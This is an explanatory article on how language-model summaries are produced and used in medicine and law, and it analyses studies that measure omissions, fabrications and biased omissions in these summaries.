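# Language-model summaries in legal and medical decisions: omission, overconfidence and accountability

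## How language-model summaries are made and used in medicine and law

A language-model summary is a shortened account of documents or speech, written for a human reader by a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to generate text. Clinicians use these summaries to prepare for visits, write up consultations and hand patients over to colleagues. Lawyers and judges use them to work through testimony, case files and contracts. The source record is the material being summarized, such as a patient's chart, a recorded consultation or a lease. Some readers know the source record well and use the summary to find things in it quickly, while others act on the summary without ever opening the record. Researchers have measured errors in medical summaries far more than in legal ones, but law has more published rulings on who is responsible for the result.

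### Why professionals want summaries

The main reason for summarizing medical records is their length. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the earlier notes that emergency physicians in one US health system could open when a patient arrived. The median visit had 5 notes and about 1,700 words in 2006, when the system introduced its electronic record, and 359 notes and 58,662 words by 2022. That is longer than *Fahrenheit 451*, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. The counts exclude laboratory reports, radiology reports and anything another hospital had sent. A physician who sees three new patients an hour has twenty minutes for each, and the examination, tests and treatment leave a few minutes at most for reading.

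Clinicians elsewhere have a little more time. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which chart review took over five minutes per patient. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an experiment with simulated primary care records, clinicians needed a median of seven minutes to take in a record of only ten contacts with the practice.

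Trials produce a similar amount of paper. *Judging AI* (2025), an article by the federal judge who tried a challenge to Texas's 2021 election law, describes the case, which had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. By a common estimate, an experienced lawyer or paralegal can summarise 25 pages of deposition testimony (sworn answers that a witness gives before trial) in an hour. At that rate the transcript alone would take more than 200 hours, and the judge's clerks and interns worked much more slowly.

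### From source record to summary

Computers could summarise text long before LLMs existed, mostly with extractive systems, which copy sentences unchanged from the source. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractive system for discharge summaries, the documents that explain a patient's illness, hospital stay and treatment when the patient leaves. The program either assigns each sentence in the notes to a section of the summary or discards it, and it links every sentence it keeps to its place in the notes. It discarded most sentences, and the summaries were terse. Copying therefore doesn't prevent omissions, and a copied sentence can mislead out of context, but readers can be sure that a person wrote it.

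An LLM summarises abstractively, which means it generates new sentences. It writes them a fragment at a time, and each fragment is a likely continuation of the instructions, the source text and the summary so far. This lets it merge four notes into one sentence or turn a specialist's shorthand into plain English, but it does not guarantee that the new sentence keeps the original meaning.

The system gathers documents before the model generates a summary. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested, made by the record-software company Epic Systems, drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes. With Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, the user chooses the data sources and the time range. In both cases, documents outside the selection do not affect the summary.

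The selected text then has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can accept at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The median chart that Patterson and colleagues counted in 2022 had 98,308 tokens. The version of the Epic tool that physicians at UC San Diego tested in August and September 2024 allowed 8,192 tokens for input and output together, about a twelfth of that chart. Context windows have grown since. Kahl and colleagues mention 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, so a chart of median length would now fit in either.

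It is debatable how many patient charts are still too long for a model's context window. Landes and colleagues seem too pessimistic in arguing that even a window of 2 million tokens is too small for the longest hospital stays. The largest stay in their data has 1,233 notes, which would have to average over 1,600 tokens each to fill that window. Patterson and colleagues' medians work out at fewer than 300 tokens a note, although intensive care notes may well be longer.

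When a record is too long, or when processing all of it would be slow or expensive, engineers have several ways to shrink it:

- **Truncation.** The system cuts the text at the limit. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) notes that if recent notes get priority, the patient's earlier history may drop out.
- **Filtering.** A smaller program keeps only certain sentences. The same paper tested a filter that kept every sentence naming a medical problem.
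- **Retrieval.** The system cuts the record into passages, scores each one for its similarity to the user's question and gives the model only the best matches. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of decision-making from long patient records, cut each record at calendar dates into passages of up to 10,000 characters.
- **Summarising in stages.** The model summarises pieces and then works from those summaries. *ObGynLongBench* also tried a rolling version that moves through the history seven days at a time.

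The Texas judge's experiment shows how summarizing in stages can take the final text far from the record. Software from the vendor Merlin used an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write 1,685 summaries of the trial documents and then a 12-page answer to the judge's question based on those summaries. The judge found two or three of the 12 pages relevant.

The prompt, which tells the model what kind of summary to write, comes last. The Epic tool at UC San Diego used one fixed prompt everywhere, so emergency physicians and family doctors received summaries that followed the same pattern, although the two groups look for different things. ChatEHR users type their own requests.

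### Four ways a summary can mislead

One invented example is a patient whose chart records a severe reaction to penicillin, a daily 3 mg dose of the blood thinner warfarin, and a spot on a lung scan that is "possibly scarring". Another is a supply contract that renews automatically each year, requires 90 days' notice to end, and obliges the supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to deliver within ten days.

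| Error | Definition | In the patient's summary | In the contract summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out information in the source record | No mention of the penicillin reaction | No mention of automatic renewal |
| Fabrication | Nothing in the source supports the content | "Former smoker", when no note mentions smoking | A penalty for late delivery that the contract lacks |
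| Inaccuracy | The content is in the source, but the summary reports it wrongly | Warfarin 5 mg | 30 days' notice |
| Overstatement | The claim is more certain or wider than the source's own | "The scan showed scarring" | "The supplier guarantees delivery in ten days" |

An omission is material if it could change the decision the reader is using the summary to make. A penicillin reaction is material to a doctor choosing an antibiotic but probably irrelevant to a physiotherapist planning knee exercises, so a summary that omits it can serve the physiotherapist well but endanger the doctor's patient.

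Published studies use different terminology. "Hallucination" usually means fabrication. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) use it that way in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, which describes ChatEHR, and count inaccuracies separately. Kahl and colleagues group hallucinations with other erroneous information, including a summary that misreported the severity of a patient's heart-valve disease, an error that counts as an inaccuracy under the definitions above.

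### What the reader already knows

A reader's chance of catching any of these errors depends on what the reader can compare the summary with.

A *witness* was present at the event. This is usually a clinician using an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to sign. If the patient mentioned chest pain and the draft omits it, the clinician can notice, at least while the memory is fresh. A *source reader* has read the record but was not necessarily present. An example is a lawyer who has worked through a contract and wants a one-page version for the client. A *summary-only reader* has read the summary instead of the record and has nothing to compare it with.

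Readers of the same document can be in different positions. Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, a list of the company's products, includes a function that drafts the nurse's end-of-shift note. The nurse who worked the shift checks the draft as a witness, while the nurse who takes over may well read it as a summary-only reader. Scribe notes also reach readers in different positions, because a signed note joins the chart and becomes source material for later chart summaries. If the witness missed an omission, a later source reader cannot find the missing fact in that note.

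Some clinicians sometimes read only the summary. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, followed 22 clinicians at NYU Langone Health who used Epic's summaries before outpatient visits. In a survey after one month, five of them (22.7%) said they had sometimes skipped the full notes because of the tool. Five volunteers who like new technology cannot establish a rate for the profession, but clinicians have little reason to make up such an admission.

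### Use in hospitals and clinics

Epic matters more than any other supplier because many hospitals already keep their charts in its software. It holds 43.7% of the US market for acute-care record systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Its tools write chart summaries before outpatient visits, updates on inpatients, discharge summaries and scribe notes. In February 2026 Epic reported that clinicians were using its chart summaries over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. Fierce Healthcare reported that more than 300 health organisations had the chart summaries by August.

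These are Epic's own numbers, and its announcement does not define a "use". At NYU the summary appeared whenever a clinician opened the chart before a visit, so the 16 million may include many summaries that nobody read. Enthusiasm also varies with the setting. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's notes from Epic's user conference, describes a pilot at Hartford in which outpatient use dropped quickly but the hospital ward team was delighted with the drafts of patients' hospital courses.

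Stanford built its own system, ChatEHR, which Shah and colleagues describe as a chat window inside the record system. When a clinician asks a question, the software assembles the patient's record and chooses a model that can take that much text. If none can, it splits the record into pieces and processes them in parallel. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025, and used a training video to stress the need to verify answers. In roughly three months, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. Summaries were the most common request, at about 30% of queries, and three quarters of sessions consisted of a single question and answer. Other hospitals are building similar tools. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* (2026), an assistant that works inside Epic and cites its sources, was in testing in January 2026.

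National figures are broader and less exact. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of US hospitals had an LLM inside their record system in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to add one within a year. The survey question covered every use of such a model, including scribes and draft messages. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's 2026 survey found 81% of physicians using AI, again for any purpose.

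How much time the summaries save is much less clear. Shah and colleagues value ChatEHR's chat window at about $2.2 million a year in physicians' time, but they assume that each query saves ten minutes. Silberlust and colleagues found that chart review fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds a visit after summaries were introduced, a change that was not statistically significant. The slowest reviewers saved the most time, 49 seconds. Clinicians choose when to query ChatEHR, perhaps for complicated patients, so a query could plausibly save more time than a summary that appears at every visit, but ten minutes still looks generous.

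### Use in law firms and judges' chambers

Lawyers use LLMs to condense depositions, case files and correspondence, and to extract the main terms and risks from contracts. Surveys show that AI use among lawyers is common and rising, though their estimates vary. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) found that 62% of Texas attorneys used AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), a survey of 506 US lawyers, found that 70% of those in law firms used AI at least weekly, and that the share using it three or more times a week had risen from 27% to 47% in a year.

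Summarising is a large part of this. It was among the top four uses in the Law360 survey, and The Daily Record (2026) described a law-firm survey in which document review was at 74% and document summarisation at 73%, just behind legal research. Contract review ranked as the most valuable use in Ironclad's *State of AI in Legal* (2026), though Ironclad sells contract software and its respondents may also favour contract uses.

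Judges have adopted these tools more slowly. The judge in *Judging AI* used Merlin's summaries of testimony, which linked to the transcript, as a starting point for finding evidence. He tried using the software to draft findings of fact only after publishing the court's own. He had heard the testimony live, which made the summaries fairly safe for him to use.

The best evidence on judges in general comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a December 2025 survey of 502 judges randomly sampled from a study population of 1,738 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed in the survey. The most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). The survey did not establish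 how much of that reviewing involved reading a summary instead of the document.

A random sample is an advantage over the lawyers' surveys, but a response rate of 22.3% removes much of that advantage. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and those who use it quietly may have preferred not to. The replies imply that 69 judges had used a tool. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used one, the share in the whole sample would be about 14%, so the true figure could be far from 60%. Only six of the replies came from appeal judges.

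## What makes an omission matter

Every summary leaves things out, so not every missing fact should count as an error. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stephanie, a 49-year-old who has felt tired and dizzy for months. GPT-4's summary of her history omitted five facts from her conversation with the doctor: she ate two cheeseburgers at McDonald's, she visited the mountains of Vermont, her heart function is slightly reduced, she has had no breathlessness, and her haemoglobin is low. Her doctor doesn't need to know about the cheeseburgers, but low haemoglobin means that her blood carries less oxygen, which could explain the tiredness. A doctor who doesn't know about it may investigate the wrong cause.

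Two tests can identify which omissions matter. The counterfactual test is whether the reader would have decided differently with the fact restored. The customary test is whether a competent professional would have included it. The counterfactual test is closer to what patients and clients care about, but applying it requires knowing what the decision is. The customary test can work without that knowledge because it relies on what professionals usually write.

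### Would the fact change the decision?

MED-OMIT applies a version of the counterfactual test to notes of medical consultations. It uses the differential diagnosis, a doctor's list of the conditions that might explain the symptoms, as a stand-in for the decision. A language model does all the work:

1. It breaks the conversation into separate facts and marks those missing from the summary. The marking is strict, so a summary that turns "severe pain" into "pain" has omitted a fact.
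2. It reads the full conversation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses.
3. It rates each fact's importance to that list as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
4. It groups the facts that support or count against a diagnosis through the same bodily mechanism. A fact in a group of *n* scores 1/*n*.

Each omitted fact receives the highest of its scores from the last two steps, and the summary's total is the sum of these scores. The grouping is meant to keep a fact from being undervalued when it is the only sign of a condition. Fever, headache and chills all point to inflammation, so a doctor who loses one still has the other two. But if eating iceberg lettuce is the only sign of a *Listeria* infection, omitting that fact adds a full point even when the infection is unlikely.

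Three doctors checked 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the doctors' forms already contained the model's answers to three of the four questions.

A bigger problem is that the method never restores a fact to see what changes. Instead, the model estimates each fact's importance against its own list of diagnoses, so a fact that points to a disease missing from the list gets a low score, even if it might have led a doctor to that disease. Stephanie's trip to Vermont scored 0.1, although Schumacher and colleagues note that it could be critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry.

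### Would a competent professional have included it?

Doctors wrote hospital summaries for decades before LLMs existed, and each one shows what its author thought worth including. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to automate the customary test. Their system, built at Stanford, checks the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

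The training data came from 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical center, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's written hospital course. It assigned a 2 if the clinician had stated the same fact (5.9% of sentences), a 1 if the sentence only added detail to something the clinician had stated (30.5%), and a 0 if the hospital course contained nothing related (63.5%). A smaller model then learned to predict whether a sentence would score above 0, using its wording, its place in the record, how often it recurred and the sentences around it. This prediction is the sentence's *salience*, the estimated probability that a clinician would include its content.

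*Coverage* is the same 0-to-2 score applied to the new, machine-written summary. An LLM assigns it, but only to the most salient sentences. The candidate omissions are then

$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \text{TopK}(S; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{s \in S : f_{\text{cov}}(s, \hat{B}) = 0\}$$

Here *S* is the set of sentences in the record and $\hat{B}$ is the summary. The formula takes the *K* sentences with the highest salience and keeps those with a coverage of 0. Lin and colleagues set *K* at 100, which limits the LLM's work on a long record. Checking one summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. A sentence with a coverage score of 1 does not count as omitted, so OmitEHR excludes many of the partial omissions that MED-OMIT counts, such as a missing date or measurement.

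On 750 admissions held back from training, the salience model ranked a randomly chosen salient sentence above a non-salient one about 83% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini when asked directly what a physician would include. OmitEHR checks only the top 100 sentences, which contained about half of an admission's salient sentences. These scores also depend on labels from GPT-5-mini. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than the salience model (86% to 82%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

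The clinical review is better evidence. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital-course summaries for 25 admissions. Two board-certified clinicians independently judged the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each admission. They also judged ten per admission from a rival system in which GPT-5-mini chose the salient sentences. The clinicians did not know which system had produced which list.

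| Clinicians' verdict | OmitEHR (250 candidates) | GPT-5-mini (250 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful omission, according to at least one | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Meaningful omission, according to both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| At least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 summaries | 12 of 25 summaries |

OmitEHR clearly found more. The two systems did about equally well on their top candidate, so its lead came from candidates further down the lists.

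Whether an omission matters is open to dispute. Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's 250 candidate omissions using the same notes and summaries, and they disagreed on 70. One accepted 117 and the other 95. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.43. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about importance. Of the 179 candidates that at least one clinician rejected, clinicians objected to 146 because the fact did not matter enough and to 66 because the summary already covered it. At least one clinician accepted 141 candidates and both accepted 71, so an average summary had 5.6 meaningful omissions among its ten candidates if one clinician's judgment is enough, and 2.8 if both must agree.

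Even the lower figure may be a little high. Neither clinician had treated the patients, so each candidate came with a short explanation from another language model, which had been told to point out what the summary did not state. The candidates also included no decoys, such as trivial sentences, to test how readily the reviewers said yes. On the other hand, the review covered only OmitEHR's top ten candidates, and Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions it missed.

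*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related system for flagging errors in medical summaries, reports the same disagreement. On short consultation notes, the system failed to flag 6.7% of the important omissions according to one clinician and 21.0% according to another. The comparison covers only 15 documents, but it suggests that an omission rate means little without knowing who decided what was important.

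### Hard cases

Normal findings are easy to leave out because they don't report a problem. Stephanie has heart failure, had been eating salty food and had some swelling in her legs, so her doctor might well wonder whether her heart was getting worse. Her lack of breathlessness, even when lying flat, counts against that. MED-OMIT gave this fact a score of 0.1, the same as it gave the cheeseburgers she had eaten. Medical custom treats such findings better, since students learn to record the absence of symptoms that would point to a suspected disease. A program that learns from this custom still has to distinguish these findings from boilerplate like "All other systems reviewed and are negative", which Lin and colleagues use as an example of a sentence that supports nothing in the summary.

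Each program measures something narrower than the test it represents, so both could miss an important omission, such as an old penicillin allergy. The allergy easily passes both tests when a doctor is about to prescribe an antibiotic. But MED-OMIT would probably give it a low weight, because an allergy rarely changes the list of possible diagnoses. OmitEHR may well have learned that allergies don't belong in the hospital course, because hospitals usually record them in a separate part of the discharge summary.

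Contracts are often summarized before anyone knows what decision the summary will inform. Suppose a lease forbids subletting except to a company in the tenant's own group, and the summary mentions only the ban. The omission makes no difference to most tenants, but one who wants to move a subsidiary into the building may give up a plan that the lease allows. It is safer to follow lawyers' custom when deciding what to include, because a careful lawyer keeps the exception without knowing which client will need it. By leaving out the exception, the summary also overstates the ban.

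A doubt raised only once can be lost when later notes repeat another explanation. For example, one radiologist might mention possible cancer, and the next five notes might refer only to scarring. MED-OMIT's grouping rule would give a full point to the only fact pointing to cancer, provided that cancer is on the model's list. Clinicians' usual practice is a less clear guide. In the OmitEHR data, the number of times a sentence recurred predicted its salience hardly better than chance, so clinicians were not simply keeping whatever the notes repeated. But if doctors tended to drop isolated doubts from their summaries, a model trained on those summaries would learn to drop them too.

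A summary can include a fact but put it in the wrong place. For example, it might leave the allergy line blank but mention, under past hospital stays, a rash after penicillin. OmitEHR's coverage check accepts content from anywhere in the summary, so it would not flag an omission. But a doctor who checks only the allergy line before prescribing would still miss the rash. The counterfactual test would catch this problem, as long as it considers how the doctor actually reads.

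### How facts get lost

The simplest cause of an omission is that the model never receives the document. In February 2026 UCLA Health began a trial of Epic's outpatient chart summaries with 284 clinicians. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the tool can summarise at most 24,000 characters (roughly 4,000 words) or 30 notes, and it selects recent notes automatically unless the clinician picks others. The median emergency chart in Patterson and colleagues' 2022 count was more than ten times as long as the character limit. UCLA's outpatients may have shorter charts, but a note recording a reaction to penicillin twenty years ago could easily be left out.

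*MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising patient records, explains that a model cannot recover a fact it never received but can still write a coherent answer from a partial record. A better model would not help with this, and the prose reads just as fluently whether or not the record was complete. At the time of the registration, UCLA did not store the summaries in the chart, which would make it hard to establish afterwards what a physician had read.

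Models can also miss information in text they do receive. The best-known explanation is the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long input than from its ends. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) looked for this effect in real patient records by dividing each timeline into ten bands. Models answered 59.5% of questions correctly when the answer was in the best band and 37.6% when it was in the worst.

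This is weaker support for the effect than it appears. Accuracy was highest 20–30% of the way through the record and lowest 70–80% of the way through, which the theory does not predict. Average accuracy in the middle was only 2 points lower than elsewhere. The models were also old, such as GPT-4-32k and Vicuna. *LooGLE v2* (2025) provides evidence against the effect. Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.04 on long documents with most of the middle cut out and 24.16 when the middle was largely restored, so the model was clearly using it.

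There is stronger evidence that input length itself hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, coding and question answering. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Newer models handle long inputs better when the task is easy. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several tasks with inputs of at least 128,000 tokens, but their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. Summarising a medical chart is probably one of the harder tasks, because nobody tells the model which facts to look for.

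Summaries of legal files show a similar decline. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used a 26-item checklist to compare 12 models' summaries of 100 civil rights cases with experts' summaries. The cases ranged from roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 10% lower on the longest cases than on the shortest. The models were especially poor at reporting settlements, which were rare in these cases and usually appear near the end of the documents.

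Dou and colleagues also tried feeding the documents to models in pieces and updating a list of checklist items after each piece. These lists contained more of what the experts had included, with recall 28 points higher on average than in the top five models' summaries. Some of that gain must come from the format, since a list can grow while a summary has to stay short. The lists also accumulated errors, because a wrong entry from one piece tended to remain after later updates.

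Compression forces some omissions whatever the model does. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label important source sentences that were missing from summaries of several kinds of medical text. In radiology reports, where the source was 1.6 times as long as the summary, these made up 9.3% of source sentences. For hospital courses the ratio was 6.7 and the share 48.6%, and for discharge summaries the figures were 10 and 61.0%. The share did not always rise with the ratio, since biomedical articles had the highest ratio, 12.9, but a share of 43.5%.

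The 61% is based on GPT-5's labels, which marked what deserved a place in a good summary. That is a much looser standard than what would change a decision, so the figure shouldn't be read as a rate of material omissions. An average discharge record had about 358 sentences and its summary about 36, so the labels imply that the summary lacked more than 200 important sentences, far more than it could hold at that length, even allowing for the repetition in hospital notes.

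Some compression is avoidable, though. For the longest cases in *GAVEL*, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the proprietary models wrote between 500 and 800. Those models left out material that would have fitted in a summary as long as the experts'.

The instructions often give the model no basis for choosing what to keep. In the OmitEHR study, Gemini's prompt contained the notes and a request for a "Brief Hospital Course", but no information about who would read the result or what that person had to decide.

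Naming the decision would probably help, but the evidence is limited. Basu built a small filter that selects sentences from a record for a model to read. Showing the filter the clinician's question improved its recall of answers from the middle of the record by 23.8 points. However, this was a pilot with 83 questions, and a selected sentence counted as a success if it shared even one longer word with the answer. A model can also omit information when its prompt specifies what to include. The *GAVEL* prompt defined all 26 checklist items, but Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled only 55.3% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries.

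### Omissions that fall unevenly

An omission that looks harmless in one summary can do harm if it happens more often to one group of people. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for this using social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. Rickman used Llama 3 to create a second version of each description with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the summarising model.

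Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma, released the same year, showed many:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The overall differences were modest, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but individual pairs could differ greatly. One man's summary mentioned treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall. The woman's summary, based on the same record, mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications".

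The differences between Gemma's summaries of men and women came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries, rather than from illnesses invented for men. Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, of a term that the source did not support. Councils allocate care according to need, so a manager who relied on these summaries could plausibly give a woman less help than a man in the same condition. Rickman did not test whether managers would do so. The records were short, at no more than 500 words, and the Gemma model was a small one from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current systems.

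Neither test of materiality would reliably catch this pattern when applied to one summary at a time. "Health complications" is a reasonable phrase, and a reviewer who saw only the woman's summary and her record might accept it. The difference becomes obvious only when her summary is compared with the man's.

The customary test is also weak because custom can be unfair. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analysed 1.8 million caregiver notes from a large US hospital. Physicians wrote less about the pain of Black and Asian patients than of white patients, and they focused more on women's emotions and on men's bodily diagnoses. If clinicians' summaries have the same slant, a system that learns from them what is important could rank a Black patient's pain as less worth including, and then fail to flag its absence.

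## How often clinical summaries omit, distort or invent

Published fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who report such studies. Some of that range comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers count errors. Rates per sentence are far lower than rates per summary, and reviewers who look for every error find more than doctors who report only the errors they happen to notice. In four studies, clinicians judged whole summaries and reported omissions in roughly 18% to 47% of them and fabrications in 2% to 42%. Omissions were more common than fabrications in all four.

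### From sentences to notes

The 1.47% figure comes from employees of Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of consultations, mostly mock ones in which actors played the patients. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts or procedures, each on 25 transcripts, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes, at least two to each note, and senior clinicians settled disagreements. The doctors found no support in the transcript for 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). They also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

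Asgari and colleagues call all 191 sentences hallucinations, but they classify only 82 as fabrications. Another 56 contradicted the transcript, and the rest mixed up unrelated topics or gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. The omission rate looks small partly because its denominator includes every greeting and repeated question in the conversation. The doctors found an average of 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 unsupported ones per note.

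Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. By that standard, 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions were major, and they conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

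Clinicians sign whole notes, so it is more useful to know how many notes contain an error. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and errors in different sentences are independent, the chance of at least one in a note of *n* sentences is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and these occur independently, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, which raises the chance to 35%. Counting only the 82 fabrications lowers the 20-sentence figure to 12%.

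Errors are probably not independent, because they tend to come in groups. A model that gets a drug's name wrong may repeat it in the history, the medication list and the plan, so one mistake produces three wrong sentences. Some consultations are also harder to write up than others. The prompt also matters a great deal: one of the Tortus prompts led to 9 hallucinations in 25 notes, while a procedure that first broke the transcript into separate facts led to 54. When errors are grouped, the same total affects fewer notes. If the 191 sentences had come in groups of three, they would have affected only 64 of the 450 notes, or 14%. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, 26% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

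The overall rate is also an average across all 18 experiments, including some that made the notes worse, and the best results were much better. Over one series of four prompts, major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to none, and the last version produced only three hallucinations. However, the team seems to have revised and scored its prompts on the same transcripts, so they would probably perform somewhat worse on new consultations.

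### Summaries of patients' charts

A chart summary condenses notes that several people wrote, often over many years. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 randomly chosen emergency department visits at the University of California, San Francisco. It checked each section of each summary for inaccuracies, fabrications and omissions of clinically relevant information.

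Kahl and colleagues relied on what physicians chose to report. Ten physicians at UC San Diego wrote free-text comments on 147 summaries from the Epic tool, and other physicians sorted the comments into categories.

For ten weeks in 2025, Stanford tested a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that drafted hospital-course summaries every night for patients on one general medicine unit. The system emailed the drafts to the 11 attending physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them. The pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians reviewed 100 of the unedited summaries. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reported the error rates.

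| Study | System | Omissions | Inaccuracies | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | 47 of 100 summaries | 10 of 100 | 42 of 100 |
| Kahl and colleagues | Epic tool, August–September 2024 | 46 in 147 summaries | Counted with fabrications | 5 in 147 |
| Stanford pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro, August–October 2025 | 25 of 100 summaries | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The fabrication rates are hard to reconcile. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much newer model than GPT-4, which probably explains part of the gap between 42% and 2%. But Kahl and colleagues' physicians were also using a tool from 2024, and they reported few fabrications. They could comment on anything, and 71 of their comments were positive. A physician commenting freely may not notice an invented detail that has no consequences, or may not mention it. The UCSF reviewers, who checked summaries section by section, were much more likely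 to catch it.

Most of the errors seem to have been minor. At UCSF the average error scored 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The Stanford physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of their 100 summaries. Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors. "Rare" is fair for fabrications but not for omissions, which occurred in one summary out of four. TechTarget reports that the researchers saw the high omission rate as the biggest remaining obstacle.

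A preprint of August 2026 reports a far worse result for a product that hospitals already use. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes how Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated Epic's IP Insights across seven hospitals. They built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts and looked for support for each one. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of every 60 facts in an average summary.

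Seven false statements in every summary would make the tool very hard to use safely, so the detector's reliability matters a great deal. Physicians agreed with it on 96.95% of facts, but the test covered only 295 facts from five summaries. The 3% disagreement is also large relative to the 12% of facts the detector flags. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true error rate could range from about 9%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to about 15%, if every one was a missed error. A bigger worry is that five summaries can't represent the other 671. Yesil Science treats every flagged fact as a fabrication, though some may well be inaccuracies.

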